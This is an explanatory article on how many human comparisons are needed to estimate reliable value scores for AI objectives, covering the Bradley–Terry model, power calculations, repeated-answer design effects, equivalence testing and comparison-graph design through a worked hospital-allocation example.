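# Sample size and reliability of human preference data for AI value estimation

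## What is estimated when people compare objectives

Value estimation from human preferences is a way to work out what an AI system should aim at. People compare two candidate objectives for the system (goals, reward functions, principles or decision rules), or two outcomes that serve those objectives to different degrees, and say which is better. A statistical model converts their answers into value scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people will pick one option over the other. Developers then use the scores to guide the system. The statistical methods are about a century old and developed in psychology and chess rating, but their application to AI is recent. The reliability of the scores depends on the number of answers, the people who gave them and the questions they were asked.

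Developers use comparisons because nobody has managed to write human values down as a formula that a machine could optimise. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it effectively impossible to capture them in a single reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever a system might do. Comparisons also help because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one without being able to write the good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a language model's outputs. Developers train a reward model on those comparisons to score new outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

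The same methods can be used when people compare objectives. One reason to ask for these comparisons is that the public can read and argue about written principles, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts with the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Another is legitimacy, especially when the system will ration something. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, argue that ethicists can offer guidance on who should get treatment, but that legitimate decisions also need information about what the general public considers fair.

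### Comparing objectives directly or through their outcomes

In a direct comparison, people choose between the objectives themselves. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) showed 51 people two "constitutions", each a list of ten principles for training a language model. The researchers had drawn the first list partly from people's written reasons and stated values, and an algorithm had inferred the second from people's choices between answers. Of the 51 people, 41 preferred the first list for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. But when another 50 people rated single principles from the lists, the researchers found no significant difference in endorsement between the two lists. The ratings were near the top of a five-point scale, which left little room for a difference to show. Even so, the result is a reason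 not to treat a score for a whole set of principles as the sum of the scores for each one.

A direct question is also hard for the respondent to answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model a person who picks a reward function as foreseeing the behaviour it would produce and choosing according to the value of that behaviour. People do not always foresee it. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of a designer who tunes a flight-shopping assistant on price and number of stops but forgets about overnight flights.

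In an indirect comparison, people choose between outcomes, and a model estimates from their choices how much weight they put on each objective. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, had 193 online workers compare policies for allocating critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each policy appeared as a row of numbers for its efficiency and fairness. The researchers assumed that a policy's worth to a respondent was a weighted sum of those numbers, and used the answers to narrow down the weights.

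Such weights are exchange rates, and they can't be interpreted without the units. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a driver who cares about speed and fuel. A city route scores −1.8 on speed and −2.0 on fuel; a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With weights of 2 for speed and 1 for fuel, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the driver takes the highway, although it is slower and speed has the larger weight. If fuel is measured in units twice as large, the fuel scores halve. With the same weights, the totals become −4.6 for the city route and −4.8 for the highway, so the driver takes the city route instead.

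A direct comparison therefore yields a score for a rule as respondents understand its wording, which a developer can use to pick a rule, while an indirect comparison yields weights for blending objectives. Someone who narrowly prefers "save the most life-years" to "treat whoever has waited longest" may well want a policy that does some of each, and a developer can't work out the right mixture from the scores for the two pure rules.

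### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of this work rests on one formula. Call the options A and B and their value scores v<sub>A</sub> and v<sub>B</sub>. The Bradley–Terry model, in the form with an inverse temperature, gives the probability that a respondent chooses A as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (v_A - v_B)}}$$

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and β, the inverse temperature, measures how closely choices follow value differences. If β = 0 or the two scores are equal, the respondent is equally likely to choose either option. As β grows, the respondent picks the higher-scoring option more reliably. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, equal β(v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>), so they are linear in the value difference. Jeon and colleagues use the same exponential rule for both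 kinds of question. For a direct comparison, they score each candidate reward function by the expected reward of the behaviour it would bring about.

The formula depends only on the difference v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of a score. A larger survey does not help, because the zero point of the scale would stay hidden even with the infinite and exhaustive set of answers that *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses to define identifiability. A winning objective may therefore still be a bad one. Lambert makes the same point about language-model outputs, where the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown and both may be wrong.

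Comparisons also leave the unit of the scale undetermined unless the analyst fixes it. Doubling all the scores and halving β has no observable effect, so analysts usually set β to 1 and let the scores absorb it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone determine neither the level nor the scale in a related model that estimates a separate amount of noise for each option. The paper's solution is to add judgements of whether an option clears a low threshold of quality and whether it clears a high one. The two thresholds give two equations for each option's two unknowns, its average score and its spread.

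The formula has several inventors. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option produces a fluctuating impression in the mind and that people choose the option whose impression is stronger at that moment. Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley–Terry model a year later, for chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this history and notes that Thurstone's version, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve, usually gives very similar fitted results.

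### A running example

Suppose that a hospital wants a tool to allocate a scarce treatment, and that its developers ask the public which of four objectives the tool should follow. Writers on medical ethics have debated such rules for years. Yousef, Alhalaseh and colleagues (2021), in *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, list nine, among them sickest first, waiting list, prognosis, youngest first and lottery. The four objectives here, with value scores assumed for illustration and β set to 1, are these:

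| Objective | What the tool would do | Assumed value score |
|---|---|---|
| Most life-years gained | Treat the patients to whom treatment adds the most years of life | 0.6 |
| Longest wait | Treat whoever has been on the list longest | 0.2 |
| Worst off first | Treat the sickest patients first | 0 |
| Lottery | Draw names at random | −0.8 |

The zero for "worst off first" is a reference point, not a judgement of that rule, which has serious defenders. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* connects the rule with the Hippocratic Oath and the intrinsic value of life. The −0.8 only places the lottery 0.8 below "worst off first" and 1.4 below "most life-years gained"; it does not mean that people find a lottery unacceptable.

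When life-years is compared with longest wait, the difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the probability that a respondent chooses life-years is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.4</sup>) = 1/1.670, or about 0.60. Against the lottery, the difference is 1.4 and the probability is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.4</sup>) = 1/1.247, or about 0.80. Out of 100 answers to each question, the developers should expect about 60 for life-years over longest wait and about 80 for life-years over the lottery.

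The model also links the odds for different pairs. The odds of life-years over longest wait are e<sup>0.4</sup>, about 1.49 to 1, and the odds of longest wait over the lottery are e<sup>1.0</sup>, about 2.72 to 1. Their product, about 4.06 to 1, equals the odds of life-years over the lottery. Hamilton and colleagues describe this product rule as one of the starting points from which the whole model follows. The rule makes a survey much more efficient, because answers about one pair carry information about others, but it is a strong assumption that real answers can violate.

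### What the developers want to know

"What do people value?" can stand for several different targets, and data that settle one may leave another wide open.

The least demanding target is identifying the best option. If the tool will follow the winning rule, the developers need to know that life-years beats its closest rival, but not whether "worst off first" beats a lottery. Similarly, Johnston and colleagues designed their survey to recommend a policy that the respondent would like, which did not require an exact picture of the respondent's preferences.

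A full ranking requires enough answers to separate each objective from the next. In the example, the hardest pair to separate is "longest wait" and "worst off first", which are only 0.2 apart. A system may need only the ranking. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that the exact scores mattered little beyond the order they implied, though its algorithm used the scores only to break ties.

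If the size of the gaps matters, the developers need the scores themselves, and some inconsistency in the answers is useful. If every respondent chose life-years over longest wait every time, any sufficiently large gap would fit the data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that, for reward functions, unlimited noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry kind reveal how far apart the options are, while noiseless comparisons reveal only their order. They add that this depends very heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, so the distances between scores depend on the model more than the ranking does. In practice, if nobody in the sample ever picks the lottery, its best-fitting score goes to minus infinity. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that prevents this: however one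 splits the options into two groups, some option in each group must have won at least once against an option in the other.

Estimating trade-off weights requires outcomes in which the objectives do not always improve together. If every policy that gains life-years also shortens the longest wait, no number of comparisons can show whether people were rewarding the life-years or the shorter wait. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had a mild form of this problem in their simulated road network, where correlations among the drivers' values made the weights harder to learn.

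The last target is a population average, for which the choice of respondents matters as much as the choice of questions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes training a language model with principles from a representative sample of the US public. Freedman and colleagues recruited online workers, called their study a proof of concept, and wrote that real use would have to involve doctors, policy-makers and other stakeholders. The method of averaging can also vary. Freedman and colleagues pooled all their respondents' comparisons and fitted a single set of scores, a step that *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) singles out. Pooled scores describe the group's combined answers and may not describe any one person in it.

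### Comparisons, respondents and options

In this field, "sample size" can refer to the number of options, comparisons, or respondents. The kidney study had eight options, which were patient profiles. These make 28 pairs, and each of 289 respondents judged every pair once, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. The number of options determines how many scores must be estimated from the data, and the number of comparisons determines how much evidence there is for each score. Only the number of respondents indicates how far the result extends to people who were never asked, provided the developers recruit respondents well.

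The four objectives in the running example make six pairs. With a budget of 1,200 comparisons, the developers could ask 200 people about each pair once, or ask 20 people about each pair ten times. Both plans yield 200 answers per pair, and a model that pools the answers would treat the two data sets alike. But only the first plan gives a fair idea of the public's preferences, because the repeated answers in the second mainly add detail about the same 20 people.

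In indirect surveys, people compare outcomes, but the unknowns are weights. Developers might show people hundreds of allocation policies to estimate only four weights, so counting the policies would greatly overstate how much there is to estimate.

### Four sources of trouble

A value score can mislead for four reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

- Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and the figure that unlimited answers to the same questions, from the same population, would give.
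- Inconsistency means that one person answers the same question differently on different occasions, or gives answers that contradict one another.
- Heterogeneity means that respondents really do value different things.
- A question measures something else when the answers to it, however many and however steady, reflect some consideration other than the preference that the system is supposed to serve.

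Collecting more answers from more people reduces sampling error, including the part caused by random mistakes in answering. It does not reduce disagreement among people, and if the question is the wrong one, the estimate becomes more precise but no more relevant.

Inconsistency within respondents and differences between them can produce the same data. The 60–40 split between life-years and longest wait would arise if every respondent leaned slightly towards life-years but answered inconsistently, or if 60 per cent always chose life-years and 40 per cent never did. A survey that asks each person once cannot distinguish the two cases, although a hospital would have good reason to treat them differently. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that studies of kidney allocation have found both kinds of variation, with individual answers both diverse and unstable.

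Questions that measure something else are harder to catch because the scores can look normal. Bell and colleagues discuss a case from a public data set in which a user tells a chatbot, in nonsense words, about a "flurk" in a "glooben". One reply asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer and asks what the two words mean. The annotator preferred the longer reply, explaining in writing that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. An analyst who saw only the choice might conclude that people like detail, when the annotator's stated reasons were about tone.

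The hospital's survey could go wrong in a similar way if it left out the circumstances. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) opens with guidance for care after a nuclear detonation, under which doctors may have to switch from treating the sickest first to treating those most likely to survive. The same respondent may put the worst off first when picturing an ordinary ward but choose life-years when picturing a disaster. Unless the question specifies the situation, both answers go into one estimate, and the developers cannot tell from the scores which situation people had in mind.

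## How many answers decide between two objectives

Sampling error is the easiest of the four problems to calculate before collecting any answers. In the simplest case, a large group of respondents each answer once about a single pair of objectives. The developers want enough answers to tell a real majority from one that arose by chance.

### The calculation for one pair

Let p be the share of the population that would choose objective A over objective B. The preference margin, δ, is the distance between p and one half, so a 60–40 split has a margin of 0.10. The developers collect n answers and test the hypothesis that p is one half. If so, each answer is like a fair coin toss, and the share choosing A in the sample has a standard error (how far it typically falls from one half by chance) of 0.5/√n.

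The developers then decide how often they are willing to be wrong. The significance level is the chance of declaring a winner when the population is evenly split. At the usual 5 per cent, they declare a winner only if the sample share lies more than 1.960 standard errors from one half. Power is the chance of detecting a margin that does exist. For 90 per cent power, the true share has to lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond that cut-off, because 90 per cent of a normal curve lies above the point 1.282 standard errors below its centre. The margin must therefore equal 3.242 standard errors:

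$$\delta = 3.242 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{and so}\quad n = \frac{3.242^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

The table applies the formula to every pair in the hospital example.

| Pair | Score gap | Expected split | Margin | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years and lottery | 1.4 | 80–20 | 0.302 | 29 |
| Longest wait and lottery | 1.0 | 73–27 | 0.231 | 49 |
| Worst off and lottery | 0.8 | 69–31 | 0.190 | 73 |
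| Life-years and worst off | 0.6 | 65–35 | 0.146 | 124 |
| Life-years and longest wait | 0.4 | 60–40 | 0.099 | 270 |
| Longest wait and worst off | 0.2 | 55–45 | 0.050 | 1,060 |

The formula is an approximation. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, derives a version that accounts for the slightly smaller standard error of an uneven split. It also cites a recommendation to add 1/δ because answers come in whole numbers. For gaps of 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2, that version gives 28, 276 and 1,074 answers, so the choice of formula makes little difference.

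To detect a margin half as wide, the developers need four times as many answers, because the standard error must also halve and it shrinks only with the square root of n. The same rule applies to the gap between two value scores when the scores are close. Near an even split, the margin is roughly a quarter of the score gap when β is 1, so n is about 42 divided by the squared gap. If respondents answer less carefully and β falls to one half, the margin halves and the developers again need four times as many answers.

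In the example, the six pairs together need about 1,600 answers, two-thirds of them for a single pair. The 1,200-answer budget from the previous section, at 200 per pair, gives more than 90 per cent power for the four easiest pairs, about 80 per cent for life-years against longest wait, and only 29 per cent for longest wait against worst off. That is enough for a hospital that only wants the winning rule, but not for one that wants the full ranking. These figures treat each pair separately, and a model that pools answers across pairs will give different figures.

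### How common close pairs are

The score gaps above are assumptions, so we need data on how often real pairs resemble the last row of the table. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the same formula to four public collections of human choices. Chatbot Arena is a website where users type their own prompts and vote between two AI models' responses. MT-Bench uses a fixed set of prompts. Pick-a-Pic covers generated images, and BigCodeArena covers computer code that voters could run. Lee counted a pair as nearly tied if its margin was 0.10 or less.

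| Data | Comparisons studied | Nearly tied | Median answers needed for the near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 model pairs | 6 (17.6%) | 506 |
| MT-Bench | 15 model pairs | 3 (20%) | 1,878 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 pairs of models on one prompt | 710 (14.2%) | about 1,600 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 model pairs | 27 (41%) | 1,364 |

Most pairs in Chatbot Arena could be decided with few answers. The median margin was 0.321, which 26 answers would detect. Only the minority of close pairs need many answers, but those are often the ones a developer cares about, because a new version of a model usually differs only slightly from the last.

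The exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture. Six pairs out of 34 is a small count, and Lee's resampling shows how much the results depend on which pairs were in the data. The margin below which the closest tenth of Arena pairs fall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.057 to 0.186, so the number of answers needed could be anywhere from about 810 down to 76. The Arena pairs all had at least 200 votes, but the image and code comparisons needed only ten to qualify. With ten votes, a pair that really splits 75–25 will look nearly tied about one time in five, and a perfect tie will look like a clear preference about one time in three. The last two budgets in the table are also about 25 per cent higher than the formula gives for the median margins Lee reports.

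Lee's figures exclude tie votes. Ties made up 11.4 per cent of votes for the median Arena pair and 21.1 per cent for the nearly tied ones, so collecting 506 decisive answers for a nearly tied pair would take about 640 votes. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side shrinks the margins, which raised the number of answers needed by about 60 per cent for the closest tenth of pairs. Anyone planning a survey on objectives with an "equally good" option should allow for the same effect.

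The people in these data were comparing AI models, not objectives. The formula still applies, since it requires only independent answers to a two-way question, and a few close pairs can still use up most of a budget. But the proportions may not be the same, because how far apart people place two allocation rules has no known connection to how much chatbots differ in quality. Some choices between objectives are lopsided. Bell and colleagues found that 41 of 51 people preferred one constitution to another, a margin of 0.30, which about 30 answers are enough to detect. Preferences between two drafts of the same principle could easily be much closer to even.

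Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 answers to find out which kind of pair one has. In his worked example, 50 pilot answers split 56 to 44 per cent, so the estimated margin is 0.06 and the formula gives a sample size of 731. But with 50 answers the standard error is 0.07, which is larger than the estimated margin. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 42 to 70 per cent, so the true requirement could be fewer than 70 answers or many thousands. A pilot that size can rule out a very lopsided split, but little else. It is safer to calculate n from the smallest margin that would change the developers' decision.

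### Whether better-placed questions can save answers

Developers might hope to economise by asking about the comparison in the situations where people's preferences are strongest. Lee examined this for prompts. Suppose that prompts fall into several types, that type i has margin δ<sub>i</sub>, and that it receives N<sub>i</sub> of the answers. Each answer then contributes evidence against an even split roughly in proportion to δ<sub>i</sub>², and the total evidence is roughly proportional to

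$$\sum_i N_i\,\delta_i^2$$

If all the types have the same squared margin, moving answers from one type to another leaves this sum unchanged. Lee's theorem covers the case in which the developers do not know which type contains the preference. Under any allocation, the preference may be in the type they have asked about least relative to its frequency. Asking about each type in proportion to its frequency protects against this worst case as well as any scheme can, to within a constant factor.

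The exception is a preference concentrated in a few types, where a two-stage design can help. Researchers ask a few questions about every type, then use the rest of the budget on the 10 to 30 per cent with the largest apparent margins. Lee replayed this design on existing votes. In Chatbot Arena it gave no improvement on average. On MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detecting a difference across 15 pairs from 6.7 to 8.1 per cent, though most pairs showed no gain.

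In the hospital example, prompt types correspond to the circumstances the survey describes, such as an ordinary ward or a disaster. Suppose people strongly favour life-years over longest wait in a disaster, but hardly at all otherwise. Two-stage questioning would find the disaster preference with fewer answers, but a developer who needs a rule for ordinary days could not rely on the result, because it would hold only for disasters.

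Lee also argues that a curated set of prompts makes differences easier to detect, but his evidence is mixed. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. However, the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than in Arena (0.321), and the closest pairs were also closer on MT-Bench.

### Why five or ten answers per question are rarely enough

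Builders of AI data sets commonly collect three to five human responses per item, but even ten can settle very little about a single pair of objectives. Five answers can never show a significant preference in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, because if people were evenly divided, all five would still agree 6.25 per cent of the time. Ten answers must split at least 9 to 1 to be significant. When 80 per cent of people favour life-years over the lottery, ten answers split that strongly only about 38 per cent of the time. For life-years against longest wait, the figure is about 5 per cent.

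A test can also combine many items, and might then need fewer answers to each. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this for a different task, deciding which of two AI models comes closer to human ratings. They fitted a simulator to real ratings, such as judgements of how toxic a social media comment is. Model A drew its ratings from the same distribution as the simulated humans, and model B from a slightly distorted one, so a good test should always favour A. For many common measures of closeness, five to ten responses per item were not enough to show reliably that A was closer. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the measure, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings.

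Whether it helps more to add raters or items depends heavily on the measure. Mean absolute error uses each item's average rating, which is steadier with more raters. Counting the items on which A comes closer than B benefits more from extra items, because a small change in an item's average often doesn't change which of the two is closer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran similar simulations for categorical ratings in *Forest vs Tree*, with a more encouraging result. For every data set, at least one measure worked with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total, though almost always with more than ten per item.

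These are simulated ratings of comments and conversations, and 25 has no special significance for a survey about objectives. The closest equivalent in such a survey is an indirect comparison that uses many outcomes to estimate a few weights. There too, a developer has to choose between covering more outcomes and asking more people about each one. The best split depends on what the developer will calculate from the answers.

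Both studies treat every response as independent, as if no rater had judged more than one item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In one data set, the same few people had rated comments in batches of 20. When its simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures and at least doubled on the others.

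### Why repeated answers count for less

The same thing happens when one person answers the same question several times. If each of P people gives m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the ordinary sample size has to grow by a factor known as the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it for students taught in groups of m:

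$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(m-1)$$

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. It estimates how many independent answers would give the same information. If 200 people answer a question five times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the 1,000 answers give as much information as about 333 independent ones.

Asking the same people more times soon adds little. With ρ at 0.5, ten answers each from 200 people are worth 364 independent answers, and twenty each are worth 381. The total can never exceed P/ρ, which is 400 here, however many times they are asked. The previous section compared asking 200 people once with asking 20 people ten times, and at the same ρ the second plan's 200 answers are worth about 36 independent ones.

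The previous section's two explanations of a 60–40 split are the extreme cases. If all respondents share the same slight leaning, the correlation ρ between one person's repeated answers is zero, and a repeated answer adds as much information as a new person's. If each person's choice is fixed, ρ is one and asking again adds nothing. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* similarly explains that the more alike the patients within each medical practice are, the closer the effective sample size is to the number of practices. At a 60–40 split, a ρ of 0.5 means that a person gives the same answer on two occasions 76 per cent of the time.

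Repeated measurements of one person can be much more strongly correlated than measurements of different people in a group. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most group correlations between 0 and 0.20. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development*, a follow-up of a trial that measured each child's weight 13 times, found a correlation of 0.57 between measurements of the same child. This gives a design effect of 7.84, so a future trial that needed about 440 independent measurements per group would have to take 3,466 measurements from 267 children per group.

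Lee's claim that correlation hardly matters in Chatbot Arena should be treated with caution because his check does not cover people who vote many times. He allowed for correlation between votes on the same prompt, but over 99.9 per cent of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there was almost none to find. A survey can avoid the problem by taking one answer per person to each question, as the kidney study did. Its 289 answers per pair are enough to detect a 60–40 split with 90 per cent power. Repeated questions are still useful for measuring how consistent people are.

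### When the survey finds no difference

Suppose the hospital asks 200 people to choose between longest wait and worst off, and 106 choose longest wait. The result, 53 per cent, is not statistically significant, but the developers would be wrong to report that the public values the two rules equally, because the true gap in the example is 0.2. A survey of 200 people has 29 per cent power to detect a gap of that size, so about seven in ten such surveys would miss it.

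A significance test cannot support the developers' conclusion. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that conventional p-values can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* goes further and argues that a true effect nearly always exists, so a larger sample would very probably have found it. That seems right for objectives, because it would be a strange coincidence if exactly half of a population preferred each of two rules. It is more useful to estimate how large the difference could be.

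In the survey, 106 of 200 answers favoured longest wait over worst off, which gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 47 to 59 per cent for the population share. This corresponds to a gap in value scores of −0.11 to 0.36. The survey is compatible with a slight preference for worst off, and also with a preference for longest wait nearly as strong as the preference for life-years over longest wait.

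The developers need an equivalence test to show that two objectives are close enough to treat as equal. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a procedure that sets the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out any difference that large. If the hospital decides that any split between 45–55 and 55–45 counts as even, it can claim equivalence at the 5 per cent level when the whole 90 per cent interval falls inside that range. The interval from 47 to 59 includes 50 but extends past 55, so the survey has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

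Showing that support for two objectives is close also takes many answers. If the population is evenly split, the hospital needs about 1,080 answers for a 90 per cent chance of passing that test, almost the same as the 1,060 it needs to detect a 55–45 preference. If the range is narrowed to 48–52, it needs nearly 6,800. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, warns that with narrow bounds usually only a meta-analysis, which combines many studies, has enough data.

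Lee advises anyone who cannot collect that many answers to report the result together with the smallest margin the survey could have detected. That margin is the square root of 2.63/n. For 200 answers it is 0.115, so the hospital could report that its survey was likely to detect a split of about 61–39 or wider but could easily have missed a narrower one.

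## How precision depends on the number of objectives and the pairs compared

The calculations for single pairs use only the answers about that pair, but a model that fits all the scores together can also use the answers about other pairs. How much this improves precision depends on how much information each answer adds and which pairs the developers choose.

### What one comparison adds

Fisher information measures how much one observation adds to the precision of an estimate. In large samples, the squared standard error is one divided by the total information. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1, a comparison that goes to A with probability p carries information p(1 − p) about the score difference between A and B. Information here is the squared rate at which p rises with the score difference, divided by the variance of a single two-way answer. Both the rate and the variance equal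 p(1 − p), so one factor cancels.

Each answer provides the most information about the score difference, 0.25, when people split evenly. This falls to 0.16 at an 80–20 split and 0.01 at 99–1. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, explains that nearly certain answers provide little information. With 100 answers to an evenly split question, the total information is 25 and the standard error of the score difference is 1/√25, or 0.20.

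Near-even pairs need the most answers to show which objective leads, as the previous section explained, but their gap can be estimated more precisely from a given number of answers than the gap in a lopsided pair. With 100 answers about life-years and the lottery, where the true gap is 1.4, the standard error is 0.25. The developers can be sure that life-years leads, but the gap could be anything from about 0.9 to 1.9. With 100 answers about longest wait and worst off, they know the gap to within about 0.4 either way, but they can't tell which is ahead because the true gap is only 0.2.

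If β is not 1, the information becomes β²p(1 − p), which is why halving β quadrupled the number of answers needed in the previous section. Xing (2026) warns in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that people may split evenly because two options are close in value, or because the difference between them is large but hard to notice. In the second case, β is close to zero for that question, so the answers provide almost no information about value, no matter how even the split is.

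### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has a dot for each objective and a line between any two that respondents compare. The scores can be estimated on one scale only if the graph is connected, meaning that every dot can be reached from every other along the lines. Suppose the hospital asks respondents to compare only life-years with longest wait, and worst off with the lottery. Adding 10 to the scores for life-years and longest wait would not change any predicted answer, so no amount of data could show where those two objectives stand relative to the other two.

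A connected graph is necessary but not sufficient, because the answers can still push a score to infinity, as the first section explained. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that a questionnaire can pass the usual design checks and still have this problem once the answers arrive. If the lottery appears only against life-years and ten people answer, there is an 11 per cent chance that nobody picks it.

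The graph also determines the standard errors, which are easiest to calculate by treating the graph as an electrical circuit. Each line becomes a wire whose conductance (the inverse of its resistance) is the total information from that pair, meaning the number of answers times p(1 − p). The squared standard error of the difference between two scores is then the effective resistance between their dots, which is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole circuit between them. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves this for large graphs that are well enough connected. For a few objectives with many answers per pair, it is the standard large-sample result.

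As in a circuit, resistances add along a single route, because each step of an indirect comparison adds error. When there are separate routes between the same two objectives, their conductances add, because each route provides its own evidence.

### Six hundred comparisons among four objectives

Suppose that the hospital can afford 600 comparisons, and treat all choices as near even, so that each answer adds 0.25.

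If the developers spread the answers evenly over all six pairs, each pair gets 100, and each wire has a conductance of 25 and a resistance of 0.04. Life-years and longest wait are connected by the direct wire, a route through worst off and a route through the lottery. The wire between worst off and the lottery carries no current, by symmetry, so each indirect route has a resistance of 0.08 and a conductance of 12.5. The total conductance is 25 + 12.5 + 12.5 = 50, the effective resistance is 0.02, and the standard error is √0.02, or about 0.14. Every pair has the same standard error, by symmetry. Half of the evidence about each pair comes from questions about other pairs, so with 100 direct answers the developers can estimate each pair as precisely as they could with 200 direct answers alone.

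If the developers instead ask about only three pairs that form a chain, with 200 answers each, each link has a conductance of 50 and a resistance of 0.02. The estimated difference between neighbours therefore again has a standard error of 0.14. But the two ends are three links apart, so the resistance between them is 0.06 and the standard error of their difference is just under 0.25. The table also shows two other designs with the same total number of answers.

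| Design | Answers per pair | Standard error, pairs compared | Standard error, pairs not compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | 100 | 0.141 | – |
| Ring of four pairs | 150 | 0.141 | 0.163 |
| Star: one objective against each of the others | 200 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| Chain of three pairs | 200 | 0.141 | 0.200 two links apart, 0.245 at the ends |

All four designs measure the pairs that they ask about equally well. They differ only in how well they measure the rest.

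The gap between life-years and longest wait is 0.4. When all six pairs are compared, this is 2.8 standard errors, which gives a power of about 80 per cent. The pair-by-pair analysis in the previous section needed 1,200 answers for the same power. If the developers use a chain with these two objectives at its ends, the power falls to about 37 per cent. A chain that follows the true ranking is less of a problem because the objectives at its ends are the furthest apart, but the developers would need to know the ranking before the survey.

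The near-even assumption makes little difference here. With the example's assumed scores, the standard errors for the six-pair design range from 0.15 to 0.16.

### How the count grows with the number of objectives

Let d be the number of options and n the total number of comparisons. If the developers spread near-even comparisons equally over all pairs, the circuit calculation gives

$$\text{squared standard error of a score difference} = \frac{4(d-1)}{n}$$

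For a chain, the squared standard error of the estimated gap between the two ends is 4(d − 1)²/n. The next table gives the total number of comparisons needed to detect a gap of 0.4 with 90 per cent power, calculated from these formulas.

| Objectives | Possible pairs | Comparisons needed, all pairs | Comparisons needed, ends of a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 260 | 260 |
| 4 | 6 | 790 | 2,360 |
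| 10 | 45 | 2,360 | 21,300 |
| 20 | 190 | 4,990 | 94,900 |

When all pairs are compared, the total number of answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives, although the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. At 20 objectives, each pair needs only about 26 answers. That is far too few to settle a pair by itself, and the saving depends entirely on the Bradley–Terry rule, which links the odds for different pairs. The table also covers only one pair chosen in advance. Getting every difference right at once takes more answers, and the bound Han and colleagues prove for all pairs together includes an extra logarithmic factor for this.

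Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, asked whether a cleverer method of estimation could do better. They studied the minimax error. For each method, find the true scores for which its expected error is largest, then take the method for which this worst case is smallest. They measured error as the sum of the squared errors in all d scores, and proved that

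$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma^2 d^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{minimax error} \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lambda_2\, n}$$

Here σ = 1/β is the noise level, c₁ is a constant, and c₂ depends on how far apart the scores are allowed to be. The term λ₂ measures how well connected the graph is. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each option's share of the comparisons on its diagonal and the negative of each pair's share everywhere else. It is zero if the graph splits into separate pieces, and small if only a few comparisons join two large parts.

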